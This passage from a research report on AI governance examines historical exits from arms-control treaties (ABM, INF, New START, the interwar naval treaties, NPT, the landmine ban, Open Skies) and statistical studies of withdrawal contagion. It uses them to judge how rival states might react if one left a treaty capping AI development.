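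The two governments had signed a new arms agreement on 24 May, while the American notice was still running. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty required each to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The American exit came with a promise of deep cuts, though many people had expected it to start an arms race. The new treaty had no inspections of its own.

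The United States placed its first new interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. Russia was slow to respond with weapons of its own. It kept older missiles that START II would have banned, and around 2010 it began to deploy the Yars, a new missile with several warheads. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons as his answer to the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. One of these, a glider called the Avangard that is designed to manoeuvre past missile defences, entered service in December 2019, 17 and a half years after the United States left.

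The exit may have mattered even less than that long delay suggests, since Soviet engineers had worked on similar gliders in the 1980s and Russia needed to replace ageing missiles anyway. Russia was short of money in 2002, but the most convincing reason for the delay is that American missile defences were too small to threaten its deterrent. In February 2018 Russia had 1,444 deployed strategic warheads under the counting rules of the time, against those 44 interceptors.

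The United States could build a limited defence against states such as North Korea, and Russia kept its multiple-warhead missiles, but neither gained a decisive advantage over the other.

### The INF Treaty, 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It is harder to say who moved first here, because one party may have violated it for years before the other left.

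Russian officials had been questioning the INF Treaty since at least 2005, according to posts collected in Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to violate the treaty and accused the United States of violating it. American officials said that Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017. If they were right, Russia had chosen to stay in the treaty and cheat, and it benefited from American compliance for several years.

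On 1 February 2019, the United States announced that it would suspend its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and withdraw after the required six months. Russia suspended its own obligations the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a range the treaty had banned. It could do this so soon because the missile was a Tomahawk, which American ships had carried for decades.

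Deployment was much slower. The army needed new units and launchers, and allies had to agree to host them. The army first sent a launcher for such missiles abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines, more than four and a half years after the treaty ended and almost ten years after the public accusation.

Russia had offered in 2019 not to deploy missiles in this range unless the United States did so first. NATO rejected the offer, saying Russia had already deployed some. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped its declared restraint. Researchers identified a possible Oreshnik site in Belarus that December. The following February, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed the missile's presence in Belarus as a breach of another treaty.

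A build-up did follow, but it is hard to describe as one side racing to match the other. Russia developed and used its missiles during a war with Ukraine. The United States wanted its own largely because of China, which had never joined the treaty and had many missiles of this type. Russia gained a head start in a weapon the treaty had banned, and the United States could now put such missiles in Asia. Both could already hit the same targets from ships, submarines and aircraft, which helps explain why neither hurried.

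### New START, 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each, and to 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty allowed one extension, which the parties had used, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Neither side left early, and both had known the expiry date for five years. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) states that the two countries now have no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces.

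Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the last counts the two countries exchanged date from September 2022, when the United States had 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 540. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026), written on 21 November 2026, still treats both countries as below 700, the treaty's limit. There is thus no public sign that either has exceeded that limit in the nine months since the treaty expired, though nobody has published an official count to confirm this.

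Extra warheads are hard to detect, because a missile can carry more of them without looking any different from outside. Lewis and Stein expected that American submarines might soon go to sea with more warheads and that Russia would not know. The United States has plenty in reserve, with 3,748 warheads in its stockpile at the last official count, in September 2023. It could also reopen the four missile tubes that it disabled on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines to comply with the treaty. This would add as many as 56 launchers, which would bring the 2022 total to 715.

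Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the treaty's end on American readiness to use this reserve, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). His claim is self-interested, but it illustrates how idle capacity can make a rival nervous.

The two sides have mostly talked about restraint instead. Before the treaty expired, Putin offered to keep its numerical limits for a year. Lewis says Washington never formally answered. Lewis and Stein describe press reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Neither arrangement had inspections or agreed definitions of what counted. Woolf found no negotiations on a new treaty in July, and in late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). At Shenzhen on 19 November, the American,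 Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 missiles and bombers for as long as the other two do. He estimates that China had about 492, or 642 if it filled every silo, so none of the three would have to scrap anything. He thinks China's build-up will otherwise push Washington, and then Moscow, to expand. If that happens, the pressure will have come from China, which the treaty never covered, and the treaty's expiry will mostly have removed an obstacle to expansion.

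Nine months is a short time to judge any of this, because nuclear forces take years to plan and build. Russia took more than a decade to show its main response after the ABM Treaty ended.

### Preparation, idle capacity and the expected gain

Three features might explain why the response came so much faster in 1961 than in the other cases:

| Agreement | Preparation before it ended | Idle capacity | Gain the weapons promised | What followed |
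|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Secret Soviet preparation | American sites and staff in Nevada, little in the Pacific | Possibly decisive, in Kennedy's view | Underground tests in two weeks, atmospheric tests in almost eight months |
| ABM Treaty | American work on interceptors | Existing Russian missiles | Small against Russia | New Russian weapons over 8 to 17 years |
| INF Treaty | Alleged Russian deployment | Existing American missiles, but no ground units | Small | American test in 16 days, deployment abroad after more than four years |
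| New START | Five years' warning | Stored warheads and closed submarine tubes | Small | No visible growth past 700 launchers after nine months |

Since the moratorium scores high on all three, we can't tell which mattered most by comparing whole cases. But the later cases weaken two simple explanations. Idle capacity isn't enough to set off a rapid visible build-up, because the United States and Russia had a great deal of it when New START expired. A prepared first mover doesn't guarantee a fast response either, since the United States took years to deploy missiles after accusing Russia of deploying them.

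The American response in 1961 isolates the effect of idle capacity better. Facing the same Soviet tests, the government responded in two weeks where it had kept sites and staff, but took almost eight months where it had not. The difference was partly political, because Kennedy was more reluctant to conduct tests that caused fallout. Even so, the contrast suggests that fear of a decisive loss makes a government want to respond, and that how soon it can do so depends on its idle capacity.

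An exit from an AI treaty would probably look more like 1961 than like the other three cases. The leaver could prepare in secret, and many officials would expect the technology to bring a decisive advantage. A compute overhang would let the leaver's strongest rivals respond quickly, much as the Nevada test site did for the United States in 1961. A counter-sprint from at least one capable rival is therefore likely and could start within weeks. This conclusion relies heavily on a single case, in which the remaining party was already inclined to leave.

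The slower cases would be a better guide if governments saw AI above the cap as useful but not decisive, or were confident that their existing forces would still deter an attack. The United States and Russia could wait because each could destroy the other regardless of any new missile. A government would have less reason to wait if it feared that AI might let its rival disable those forces.

### Copying a known weapon

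In all four cases, both sides broadly understood the weapons they were competing to build. A state that fell behind knew from its own earlier work that a better warhead or missile was possible, and roughly what it would take to build one. It could also tell when it had enough. After the first thousand warheads, another hundred changes little, which is partly why the United States and Russia could tolerate unequal numbers.

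A state sprinting towards AI far beyond existing systems would not know exactly what it was trying to build. A follower might copy the leaver's approach and find that it had copied a failure, or stop just short of the advance that mattered. It might also learn less about its rival than it would in a nuclear race. Nuclear tests can be detected from abroad, and American scientists learned a good deal about Soviet designs by analysing debris that drifted out of the Soviet Union. A state that trained a powerful model and used it only inside its own laboratories would leave much less for others to study, so its rivals would have a poorer idea of how far behind they were when deciding how hard to race.

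A follower may catch up faster in AI than in an arms race, because it can copy stolen software far faster than it could build missiles. But the Soviet Union's head start in nuclear testing in 1961 produced data that its scientists needed years to analyse, which gave the United States time to catch up. If a leaver's new AI could do much of that analysis itself, an eight-month delay could hurt the follower far more than it hurt the United States.

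## Arms treaties with many parties and whether other members left

Only treaties with more than two members can show whether others leave after one does. The closest precedent for an exit followed by a general arms race is from the 1930s, when Japan left the treaties limiting warships and the other great powers also built up their navies.

### Japan and the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of five powers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy less. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended a ban on new battleships until the end of 1936.

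Japan's naval leaders had long resented a ratio of 60%. Zimm (2009) explains in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* that some of them assumed an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% larger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's if Japan had 70% of American tonnage, but 67% larger if Japan had 60%. American planners assumed that a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed from its base, or 30% by the time it reached the western Pacific. For them, a 10:7 ratio meant an even fight and 10:6 a slight American advantage. Both navies therefore thought the difference between 60% and 70% could decide a war.

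Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was ending the Washington treaty. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1934), expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, and notice from one party ended it for all five, as under the dissolve rule in the coalition models. No other government therefore had to decide whether to follow Japan out. The treaty's limits lapsed on 31 December 1936, the day the London treaty also expired.

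The other members tried to keep some limits in place. At a new conference in London, Japan proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers and giving itself equality in smaller ships, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). Britain and the United States refused to change the ratio, and the Japanese delegation walked out. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty without Japan. It capped each battleship at 35,000 tons and required members to tell one another what they planned to build, but it did not limit the size of a navy.

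#### The escalator clause

The London treaty of 1930 had an escalator clause, which let members build beyond its limits without leaving. When other members invoked it, the United States gained the right to build about 76,500 extra tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1938). The clause in the 1936 treaty mainly covered building by states that had not signed. If one of them built a ship beyond the limits, members could depart from the limits too, and the treaty encouraged them to agree on new ones first.

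Japan would not disclose its plans. In 1936 its navy argued that publishing them would drag the country into naval competition, according to a telegram in U.S. State Department records. By February 1938, Japan's refusal to state the size of its new battleships had made it likely that the treaty members would use the clause allowing larger ships, according to Warship Projects (2019). On 30 June, Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

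The three signatories showed some restraint in raising the limit. Britain had wanted a lower figure, and its navy minister told Parliament that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938). France had announced in April that it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, according to the newspaper report *Navy Strength*. Germany accepted the new limit on the same day as the three signatories. The Soviet Union followed in July (Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy*, 1938) and Italy in December (UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938). By the end of 1938, every major naval power except Japan had agreed to a common limit, though it was much looser than the previous one.

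The new limit was too low for what Japan was building. The battleship *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, but Zimm notes that Allied intelligence still put it at 45,000 tons in 1942. The members underestimated the ship and so raised the cap too little, rather than raising it too high out of fear.

American officials overestimated the number of ships Japan was building. In December 1937 they increasingly believed that Japan had begun three giant battleships and 43 destroyers that year, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A Bigger Navy*. The programme Japan's parliament approved in 1937 included only two giant battleships and 18 destroyers, and three of those destroyers were fictitious entries that hid the cost of the battleships. In April 1938, when Japan had already laid down both battleships, Japanese naval circles warned that American escalation would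 force Japan to build bigger ships.

#### Who built what, and why

Much of the American building had begun before Japan gave notice. Senator David Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, records that President Franklin Roosevelt allocated $238 million of unemployment relief money in 1933 to build 32 ships. In March 1934, nine months before the Japanese notice, the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised a fleet up to the treaty limits. The United States was far behind the other four powers, which had built or authorised 400 naval vessels between 1922 and 1930, compared with 11 for the United States.

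Even then Congress was slow to provide the money. In July 1938 the U.S. Naval Institute calculated that the United States had provided for 871,238 of the 1,262,618 tons the old treaties allowed, or 69%, and concluded that the country had taken no part in a naval race. Walsh, who had campaigned for a bigger navy, later wrote that a worldwide race had begun at full speed when the limits lapsed. Both could be right, since the other powers could have been racing while the United States was still building up to its old treaty limit.

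Congress first went beyond treaty strength in May 1938, more than 16 months after the limits lapsed, when it raised the authorised tonnage by about 23%. Japanese aircraft had sunk the American gunboat *Panay* in China the previous December, and the Christian Science Monitor reported that the sinking overcame the last resistance in the White House. Reports of secret Japanese construction had already brought the decision close. Congress approved another increase, of about 70%, in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France. The navy's account, in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, links this increase to the fear that British sea power might disappear.

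Britain moved sooner and began designing a new battleship in 1933, because orders had to go out in mid-1936 if construction was to begin when the ban ended, according to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*. The government approved a schedule for ten battleships in January 1936 (Navy General Board). It laid down the first two on 1 January 1937, the earliest day the treaty allowed. By August it expected to have 664,000 tons of warships under construction at the end of the year, a peacetime record, according to the newspaper report *Britain's Navy*.

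Japan laid down the *Yamato* only in November 1937, ten months after the first British battleships and about a week after the first American one. Its two years' notice of withdrawal had removed most of its head start, though secrecy preserved its advantage in ship size.

Britain also had bigger worries than Japan. Italy had begun two new battleships in 1934, and Germany and France began theirs in 1935. In *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, Maiolo dates the spiralling arms race to 1936 and treats British and French rearmament as a response to Germany and to Italy's war in Ethiopia. He traces the wider crisis to the Great Depression, which strengthened militarists in several countries. The naval build-ups therefore had a large common shock behind them. Japan's exit removed the legal limits and influenced how big American ships became, but Britain would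 probably have rearmed anyway.

#### Whether Japan's lead lasted

Japan never overtook the American navy. What it gained was a few years in which the gap was smaller than the treaty had intended:

| Date | Japanese navy as a share of the American | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 60% | Battleship tonnage under the treaty |
| 1936 | About 70% | Total tonnage, according to Zimm |
| End of 1937 | 58%, or 79% with suspected secret ships | Ships built and building, from American estimates |
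| Late 1941 | 70 to 75% | Japanese navy's estimate |
| 1943 | About 50% | Japanese navy's forecast in 1941 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | Japanese navy's forecast in 1941 |

The forecasts come from *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled for the US Army. At the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan had less than 320,000. Zimm counts 82 American and 21 Japanese surface warships under construction that December.

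Japan's leaders saw the gap widening, and it became one of their arguments for war. On 5 November 1941 the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, told the Imperial Conference that each day of delay would put Japan at a greater disadvantage. His first reason was that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race. Days earlier, the navy minister had said that Japan's chances were very good at the start of a war but doubtful if it lasted into a third year. The American oil embargo and other pressures also pushed Japan toward war.

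The counter-build-up would have erased Japan's gains, and knowing this made Japan want to use them before that happened. Maiolo's view of the whole decade is that the Western powers and the Soviet Union armed early enough and won the arms race, but this did not prevent war. A state that left an AI treaty and saw its lead shrinking might reason as Sugiyama did, especially if it expected its AI to give it a military advantage for only a few months.

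#### Whether the treaties stored up a surge

The naval treaties would be a precedent for a compute overhang if they held back construction that then came all at once. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, and concluded that there were none. A critic replied that American naval tonnage had grown almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger found a possible surge in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones, but not in those of the other great powers, and then decided that the data were too poor to rely on. He also argued that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

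The growth after 1940 is weak evidence for a surge, because the United States would have built a huge fleet for that war with or without earlier treaties. Better evidence comes from 1938, when the US Navy had only 69% of its permitted tonnage and was limited by funding from Congress rather than by the treaties. Naval Gazing argues that fleets would have been little larger without the treaties, and that the limits helped admirals by giving them a target to demand.

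Battleships were different because the treaties had banned new ones outright. Old ships came due for replacement together, and under the original age limit the United States could have replaced 13 of its 15 by the end of 1937. The Spectator (1939) reported that Britain had nine new battleships under construction or authorised by February 1939. The treaties thus seem to have bunched battleship construction together without causing a delayed surge across whole navies.

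Shipyards also lose skilled workers when orders stop, and British yards were short of them in 1937. But a compute overhang could keep growing under a treaty, so an AI race might restart faster than the naval race did.

The treaty limits also made some ships less safe, because Japan tried to get more fighting power from each permitted ton by putting heavy weapons on small hulls. In March 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm, killing most of its crew, and the navy had to modify many other ships. Competition under an AI cap can also reduce safety margins if developers try to get more capability from whatever the cap still allows.

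### North Korea's exit and the nuclear dominoes that didn't fall

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea had suspended its 1993 notice after 89 days and argued that it needed to give only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Japan and South Korea were within range of North Korean missiles and had the money, reactors and engineers to build nuclear bombs. Japan also owned about 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Both countries stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after North Korea left, and no other state left in the following 20 years.

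Moeed Yusuf reviewed decades of nuclear forecasts in *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) and found that they had generally overestimated how fast the weapons would spread. In March 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

One reason is that threatened states often had a protector. The United States has troops in Japan and South Korea and has promised to defend both, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Days after the 2006 test, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice travelled to Tokyo and Seoul to repeat the promise.

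The United States also applied pressure. It threatened to withdraw support from South Korea, which then gave up a secret weapons programme it had started in the early 1970s, and it stopped similar work in Taiwan. Japan and South Korea had other reasons not to build a bomb, since they rely on foreign trade and on imported uranium, which suppliers could cut off. Secret Japanese studies in the late 1960s concluded that a bomb would do too much diplomatic damage and that a small arsenal would not make the country safer.

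In *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (2014), Nicholas Miller disputes the idea that nuclear dominoes were always a myth. He argues that China's first test in 1964 made other states more interested in the bomb, and that fear of a cascade then led the United States to work much harder against proliferation, which helped prevent one. If Miller is right, the calm after 2003 reflects decades of effort by a powerful state, and a treaty without such a state behind it could not count on the same result.

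The American guarantees may also be weaker now. North Korea tested missiles in 2017 that could probably reach American cities, so defending Seoul could put those cities at risk. Donald Trump suggested during his 2016 campaign that Japan and South Korea might be better off with their own nuclear weapons. Polls have since found that around 70% of South Koreans favour having them, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might build them if the threat grew. Three months later the United States gave South Korea a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Persuading a threatened ally to stay in a treaty may therefore require new assurances each time the state that left gains new capabilities.

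Japan and South Korea stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after North Korea announced its withdrawal. Japan decided in December 2003 to buy missile defences, and South Korea developed longer-range conventional missiles. Both could respond to the danger from North Korea's nuclear weapons without building their own.

American allies might likewise rely on an American counter-sprint if China left an AI treaty, but neither the United States nor China would have a protector if the other left. North Korea was also far weaker than the state protecting its neighbours, and its first bombs did not threaten to overturn the global balance of power. The case is therefore good evidence about how protected neighbours respond when a weak state leaves, but poor evidence about how one leading AI power would respond if the other left.

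### The landmine treaty exits of 2025 and 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to make, keep, transfer or use anti-personnel landmines. Five members that border Russia left within two months of one another:

| State | Notified the United Nations | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 |
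| Finland | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the treaty had 166 members before the exits, so 161 stayed. Ukraine is among them, though it is no longer observing the treaty. Members may not withdraw during an armed conflict, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that it could not have foreseen its present circumstances when it joined. The think tank ICDS, in *Legality and Reality*, finds that argument hard to sustain, because the treaty is meant to restrain the use of mines in war. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in December.

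All five states blamed Russia's war against Ukraine, and this common shock explains most of the withdrawals, although from the dates alone they look like a small exit cascade. Russia, the state that the five feared, had never joined the treaty, so none of them was responding to a rival's exit. Four of the five decided together how to respond to the war. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister announced the same intention two weeks later.

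The threat from Russia doesn't fully explain the withdrawals. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, three years before the announcements, and Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. Ivanova (2026) reports that in 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving and that Estonian military officials saw no need to leave. Leaving as a group may have made withdrawal politically easier for governments whose own militaries were unconvinced, which would be a mild form of imitation.

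Stohl (2025), of the Stimson Center, offers another explanation. She argues that the United States weakened the norm when it began sending mines to Ukraine in late 2024. It had never joined the treaty but had long followed much of it. An outsider's conduct may therefore have mattered without any member setting the example.

According to ICDS, the five also left because they had seen the ban on wartime withdrawal prevent Ukraine from leaving, and they wanted to go while they still lawfully could. An AI treaty that barred withdrawal during a war or an emergency could likewise persuade nervous members to leave before one started.

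The states that left differ in their plans for mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce them, and Polish plans range from several hundred thousand to a million. As of February 2026, Latvia, which also left, had reported no plan to make or buy any.

### Open Skies and conventional forces in Europe

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights and left in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs of Russia to Washington and to keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. Their answers did not satisfy Russia. After the new American administration declined to rejoin, Russia left in December 2021, and the other 32 members stayed.

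The Open Skies Treaty is the clearest case of one exit causing another. After the United States left, Russia could no longer photograph American territory, while America's allies could still photograph Russia. The allies had less reason to leave, because they lost little and kept their right to fly over one another. Belarus also stayed, despite its close ties to Russia.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, partly because NATO members would not ratify an updated version. The NATO members kept to the treaty but stopped sharing data with Russia in 2011. Russia formally left on 7 November 2023, and the NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary.

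The states that suspended the treaty instead of leaving it kept its framework for possible later use while freeing themselves from its limits. The suspension had little effect on how much they built, because Europe was already rearming in response to the war in Ukraine and most NATO members had been well below their limits for years.

### Which members followed

| Treaty | First exit | Who followed | Delay | Main cause | Build-up |
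|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Japan, notice in 1934 | Limits lapsed for all, and three powers signed a weaker treaty | None, as the limits ended together | Japan's demand for a better ratio, then wider threats | Large and parallel, partly begun before the notice |
| NPT | North Korea, 2003 | Nobody in the next 20 years | None followed | North Korea's weapons programme | North Korean bombs, and conventional defences in Japan and South Korea |
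| Mine Ban Treaty | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, 2025 | Finland and Poland | About two and eight weeks | Russia's war | Production plans in three of the five |
| Open Skies | United States, 2020 | Russia | 13 months | Loss of equal access | None directly |
| Conventional forces | Russia, 2023, after suspending in 2007 | NATO members suspended | Same day | Russia's exit, during its war in Ukraine | Rearmament already under way because of the war |

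Most of the 161 states that kept the landmine ban and the 32 that kept Open Skies had little to fear from the exits. Members that were direct rivals of the departing state and could match it were much less likely to stay within the treaty's terms. Russia left Open Skies, the NATO members suspended the conventional forces treaty, and the naval powers gave up limits on total tonnage after Japan left. Among these rivals, only Japan and South Korea kept to the original limits, and they had a nuclear-armed ally.

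These five cases suggest that if a leading AI power left the treaty, most other members would probably stay, but its main rival would probably stop observing the limits by leaving, suspending the treaty or agreeing on a looser cap. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and in two of them other causes were already driving the build-up.

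## Statistical studies of treaty withdrawals

Researchers have also counted hundreds of exits from treaties and organisations of every kind, enough for tests that the handful of arms treaties can't support. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses the United Nations treaty register. Between 1945 and 2010, states deposited 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties. On 572 occasions a state left a treaty while others stayed in, about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

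The number of withdrawals depends on the definition. The register contains 1,430, but Schmidt excludes those in which members ended a treaty together or replaced it with a new one. Even states with a motive to leave rarely do. Weyrauch (2021), in *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, points out that a great many governments stay in organisations whose other members want quite different things.

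The 572 exits came from only 222 treaties. If they had been spread at random across all 2,579, about 510 treaties would have lost at least one member. A treaty that loses one member is therefore more likely than most to lose another. Schmidt writes that exits are contagious but doesn't test this, and the clustering could also have other causes, such as an outdated or unpopular treaty giving every member a reason to leave, or a larger treaty having more members who might leave.

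### When the largest economy leaves

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) tested contagion more directly by asking whether a member was more likely to leave an organisation the year after the organisation's largest economy left. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, used the same measure and data in their own model. The data cover 188 withdrawals from 493 organisations between 1945 and 2014, with about 162,000 observations, each for one member of one organisation in one year. The model also controls for other possible causes, such as how far a member's votes at the United Nations differ from those of its fellow members.

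The coefficient for contagion is 3.04. In this kind of model, that means the odds of leaving are about 21 times as high (e^3.04) after the largest economy has left. The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 63 times.

However, an average member had only about a 0.12% chance of leaving in a given year, and multiplying the odds by 21 raises this to about 2.4%. But if 20 members remained and decided independently, the chance that at least one would leave within the year would rise from about 2% to about 38%.

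In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that some withdrawals come in clusters but that contagion is not the norm. Most exits are by a single state with a particular complaint about a particular organisation, and nobody follows. This does not contradict the 2019 measure, which covers only exits by the largest economy and shows how much they raise a small risk. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas make the same exception, noting that other members are more likely to leave after a powerful state does.

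The exception matters more than the norm for an AI treaty, because governments would most fear an exit by the United States or China. The 2.4% is an average over all kinds of members, most of which had no military reason to match the state that left, so it is a poor estimate of what China would do after an American exit.

The 2019 measure would entirely miss the brief's main example of a domino effect. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, and eight states followed: Lithuania the same year; New Zealand, France and Portugal over the next two years; and Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia between 2015 and 2017. The measure would miss these exits because Britain was not UNIDO's largest economy. Most of the eight also left more than a year after Britain did.

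The United States had left UNIDO at the end of 1996, which cost the organisation a quarter of its budget. According to *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), UNIDO then cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of those reforms. The exit of a much bigger member therefore did less to drive out other major contributors, at least for the next 15 years.

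### Contagion or a common shock

A common shock could produce a large estimate even if no governments were influenced by each other's exits. Suppose the members of an organisation never influence one another, and each has a 0.05% chance of leaving in a calm year and a 3% chance in a crisis year. Crises cover 2% of years, and a crisis year is nearly always followed by another.

These invented numbers give an average exit rate of 0.11% a year, close to the real rate. If the largest member left last year, there is a 55% chance that the organisation is in a crisis, compared with 2% in general. Another member is therefore about 16 times as likely to leave as it would be if the largest member had stayed, though none of this increase comes from contagion. This ratio is well within the 95% range of the actual estimate.

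Measuring the first exit a year earlier shows that it came before the later exits, but not that it caused them, since a crisis could have led to both. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's controls, which include voting at the United Nations, probably remove some of this problem, because a crisis may also change how states vote. But their main model has no variable for events that affected many members in the same year.

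The historical clusters suggest that such events are common. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas identify three peaks in withdrawals:

- from 1935 to 1940, when the Axis powers and some other states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization;
- from 1949 to 1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organisations;
- in 1979, when the Iranian Revolution led states to leave the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance.

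The exits of 1949 to 1952 fit neither contagion nor a common shock very well, because Moscow could direct its allies to leave. A planned joint exit of this kind would be hard to distinguish statistically from governments copying one another. The landmine treaty exits of 2025 present the same problem, since four of the five states had coordinated their decision.

A rule change, like a war, can lead several states to leave an international organization at around the same time. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission agreed to ban commercial whaling, and Canada and several other members left at around that time. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute those exits to a shared dislike of the decision, not to states following one another's example.

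Researchers can separate contagion from the effects of a shared shock by studying exits whose cause affected only the leaver. In the early 2010s, for example, Canada left three organisations, including those for tourism and tropical timber, to save money. Canada's budget gave other members no reason to leave, so any increase in exits afterwards would be fairly good evidence of contagion. Researchers can also compare members that faced the same shock but had different relations with the leaver. If state A leaves a treaty while a war threatens B and C equally, and only B is A's rival, then contagion would make B more likely than C to follow.

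Even a clean estimate of this kind would be an average. In Granovetter's threshold model, a small change in one member's threshold can determine whether a treaty loses one member or all of them. An average over many treaties could be low because most exits lead to no others, even if a few of the treaties collapsed completely.

### Whether the organisation survives

The 2024 study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas asks whether exits kill organisations. It covers 532 organisations, of which 136 had died by 2014, and the main models cover the 485 with complete data. These are survival models, which estimate how an event changes the yearly risk of death for an organisation that still exists. The multipliers and ranges below follow from the published coefficients and standard errors:

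| Who left the year before | Coefficient | Risk of death multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | 0.455 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| A founding member | 1.664 | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | −36.989 | Almost zero | Not meaningful |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that an average exit doesn't make an organisation more likely to die, but the range around their estimate is wide enough to include a large increase or a large decrease in that risk. They also find no clear effect from the number or percentage of members leaving. An earlier version, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that an organisation was more likely to die when a larger share of its members left, so the result for percentage may depend on how they set up the analysis.

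A founding member's exit is associated with a fivefold increase in risk, but the exit may be a symptom of decline rather than its cause. For example, founding members left the Warsaw Pact when the end of the Cold War was already destroying it.

The last coefficient is too extreme to be a realistic estimate of the effect's size. A member counts as economically powerful if its economy is among the organisation's three largest or in its top fifth. Of the 51 organisations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five eventually died, so the risk can't have been almost zero. The most likely explanation is that none of the five died in the year after the exit, which is when the model measures the effect. It is safer to conclude that most organisations survive the loss of a powerful member. Some reform, and about half of the powerful members that leave come back. The United States left 12 organisations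 between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it rejoined six.

An American or Chinese exit from an AI treaty would fall into both of the last two categories, since each country would probably be a founding member and an economic power. The results for these categories conflict, and neither is conclusive.

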